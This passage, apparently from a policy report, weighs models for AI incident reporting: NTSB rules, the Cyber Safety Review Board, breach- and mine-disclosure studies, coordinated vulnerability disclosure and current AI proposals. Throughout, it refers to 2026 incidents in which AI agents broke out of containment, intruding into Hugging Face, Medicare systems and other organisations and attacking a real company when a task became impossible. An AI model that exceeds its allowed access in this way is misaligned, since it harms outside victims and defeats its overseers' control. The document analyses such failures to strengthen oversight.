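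OpenAI had far more control over the outside review of the Hugging Face attack than companies have over NTSB investigations. Under the NTSB's rules, OpenAI's engineers would have supplied the logs and corrected factual errors, and readers could have seen any disagreement about the cause. METR has better access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

Federal law also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB final report in a lawsuit for damages resulting from the accident. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule would let investigators of an AI incident write frankly about ignored warnings without supplying evidence for plaintiffs' lawsuits. It would not have prevented Senator Hawley's investigation, because the rule would apply only to lawsuits.

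The NTSB's timetable would be too slow for AI. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a goal of 12 to 24 months, and a lab may replace a model several times in that period. Other labs would need a short warning within days and the full explanation later.

Evidence is also harder to get after a containment failure than after a crash. Crash investigators can examine the wreckage, but most of the evidence of a containment failure is on the lab's own computers. A routine repair can erase it, as happened to the agents' first message board at OpenAI. A law that set up an accident board for AI would have to make labs preserve their logs as soon as they suspected an incident.

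### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried something like the NTSB for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, following an executive order of May 2021, with members from government and industry. Its three completed reviews covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software; a group of young hackers known as Lapsus$; and a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read US officials' email on Microsoft's servers.

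The third review, published in 2024, is the most useful example for AI labs. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a likely cause in September 2023 without evidence. Microsoft corrected that statement only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. Readers of the original post could not have discovered the error, because the evidence was inside the company.

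The review had some effect. Microsoft's president told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It is much harder to establish from one case whether Microsoft's customers became safer.

The board could not compel anyone to give evidence and had no legal independence from the department that ran it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. An AI board with the same structure could lose its members just as easily during an investigation that embarrassed the government or a company close to it. The NTSB is harder to abolish because Congress created it by law.

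Conflicts of interest were another weakness of the board, and they would be worse for AI. The board's industry members came from companies that compete with or sell to the companies under review. Members with a conflict could step aside, but there are so few leading AI labs that most people who understand the technology well have worked for one of them or for a rival.

### Does compulsory publicity make anyone safer?

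The best evidence comes from laws that forced companies to disclose their failures. By the end of 2009, 45 US states required organisations to tell people when someone had probably obtained their personal data. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested whether these laws worked, using complaints of identity theft to the FTC. The number of reported breaches would have been a poor measure because it rises as soon as a law forces companies to report them.

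States adopted the laws in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in identity theft in states that had a law with the change in states that didn't have one yet. They used figures for 50 states over 16 half-years and controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average, compared with 5.7% in a working version of the paper.

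That estimate is fairly fragile. A 2008 version of the same study used data only up to 2006 and found no statistically significant effect, according to the abstract reproduced in a mailing list post, *Research paper on data breaches and identity theft*. This may be because only California had a law before 2005, which left little to compare. The complaints also include thefts unrelated to breaches, so the result holds only if the laws had no effect on those thefts. The estimate could also understate the benefit, because people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to complain to the commission.

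Romanosky and colleagues suggest two ways the laws could work. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by closing an account, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices. The study can't separate the two effects. The researchers also cite critics of the laws, who warned that people would stop paying attention if they received too many notices.

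State data-breach laws offer AI legislators a useful threshold for disclosure. At least 25 states required a notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably obtained the data, while others required one only if harm was likely. If labs had to notify victims whenever an agent entered their systems, Google's judgement that its model had done no harm would not matter. The duty also depended on where the affected person lived, not where the company was. A similar rule could protect victims in places that have no AI labs.

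But the breach laws assume that the attacked company knows about the attack and has its customers' addresses. After a containment failure, the lab may be the only one that knows, and it may be unable to reach the victim, as Anthropic was in one case. It would then need a public authority to pass on the warning.

A study of US mines isolates the effect of publicity better. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator had published the same records on its website since 2000, so the law made them more visible without revealing anything new.

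Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared the mines of the 151 companies under this law with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. After the law took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell 11% more at the mines covered by the law, and injuries fell 13% more. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. They had also responded in the same way to a 2006 safety law that applied to both, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because the disaster frightened the larger companies more.

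As safety improved, coal miners at the affected mines produced less per hour, which cost the owners about 0.9% of their revenue in extra labour. The researchers think pressure from investors explains part of the effect, since mutual funds reduced their holdings in companies that had reported a serious danger. The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), also reports fewer citations and injuries and lower productivity.

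Prominence seems to matter even when the facts are already public, which is encouraging for AI labs. An incident in a company's financial report reaches people who would never read a technical post. But the citations in the mines' records came from government inspectors, who had to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so an owner couldn't improve its record by not looking for problems. AI labs have no such inspectors, so a duty to publish could give them a reason to look less hard for problems.

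A vague disclosure rule can also produce vague disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies that warned about cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to be breached later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed. A rule for AI labs would produce more informative disclosures if it required labs to report specific events, such as an agent entering another organisation's system.

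### Does detail help attackers?

A public account of a break-in could teach criminals how to repeat it. Security researchers face the same problem when they find a flaw in someone else's software, and they usually handle it through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details once users can install it. Many finders set a deadline for publishing, because a maker that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely might never fix it.

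Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces, about a week after each private report, which company and product are affected, but leaves out the technical details. Users then know that a fix should be coming, and attackers learn very little. Google kept quiet about its own model's break-ins for about seven weeks, which is less than 90 days, but a notice like Project Zero's would have appeared in early August. These rules cover software flaws and did not bind Google in the Gemini case, but they show that a company can publish a short warning without revealing an attack method.

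OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. The first report is private, and OpenAI usually needs the maker's consent to publish. The company does not commit to a fixed timetable. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, the maker doesn't respond or is unlikely to act, the law requires it, or publication is essential to protect third parties or the public interest.

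OpenAI wrote these exceptions for cases where another company is at fault, but they would also be a reasonable test for its own incidents. For example, a regulator could ask whether anyone outside OpenAI needed to know about the Medicare intrusion to protect the public. OpenAI reserves the right to depart from the policy, so it is no more binding than the company's framework for misalignment reports.

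This approach worked for the flaws in Artifactory. JFrog published its fixes well before OpenAI's full account in August, so users could already have fixed nearly all the flaws that attackers might learn about from it.

Some faults are useless to an attacker even before anyone fixes them. For example, only someone inside Irregular's test could have used its open connection. The victims' names are more sensitive, because a company whose password an AI model has just guessed is an easy target until it changes the password. A lab can withhold those names for a few days or weeks and still publish the rest.

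Coordinated disclosure works less well when the fault is in the model. JFrog could fix a program and send out an update, but no lab can quickly fix a model's tendency to attack a real company when its task becomes impossible. A lab that waited for a complete fix before describing that behaviour might wait for years. A detailed transcript could also show people how to provoke the behaviour in a model they can use themselves. The best compromise is probably to publish a description of the behaviour and the conditions that led to it, but give the full transcripts only to other labs and outside investigators. Because this makes it harder for the public to check the lab's interpretation, the outsiders who see the transcripts have to be independent.

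### Proposals for AI

Several proposals for AI incident reporting draw on these industries, but most came before the break-ins of 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events, a term from medicine for harm that appears once a product is in use. Existing agencies could act on the reports within their own fields, and legislators could see where no agency had the necessary powers.

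That would help with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but less with containment failures during training and testing, because the proposal focuses on harm after a model's release. A system modelled on medicine would have to include those failures explicitly.

The report also recommends safe harbours, but for outsiders who test AI models rather than for labs that report their own failures. Those outsiders may need the protection too, as the FTC's investigation of METR suggests.

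Wei and Heim compared nine industries and came closest to recommending aviation's arrangement, which has separate systems for learning and for holding companies responsible. They also favor collecting reports from many kinds of people. A study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least 10 others contribute, and air traffic staff add information to some reports filed by others.

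Wide coverage would matter even more for AI agents, because several organisations may each hold part of the evidence. A reporting channel open to Hugging Face, Irregular and the administrator of the German wiki might have let an analyst connect reports that meant little separately. It would also have reduced the labs' control over what outsiders learned, because a lab that kept its logs private could not have stopped a victim or a contractor from reporting.

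Wei and Heim note that bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary reporting system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute sets technical standards and, like NASA, doesn't fine companies.

The system would be hard to staff wherever it was based. NASA can hire retired pilots and controllers who understand the reports and no longer depend on an airline. Frontier AI is too young to have many retired experts, and some people who have left a lab still own shares in it. An AI reporting body could ask its analysts to sell their shares, but it would then have to pay them enough to take the job.

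Even a well-staffed body would struggle to tell whether containment failures were becoming more common. Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts place each kind of AI incident in one of six phases, ranging from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. Each phase would require a different response, such as closer monitoring or compulsory reporting. Experts could make a rough choice of phase without knowing the exact rate of incidents. But to tell rapid expansion from better detection, they would still need to know how many runs the labs carry out and how many they check.
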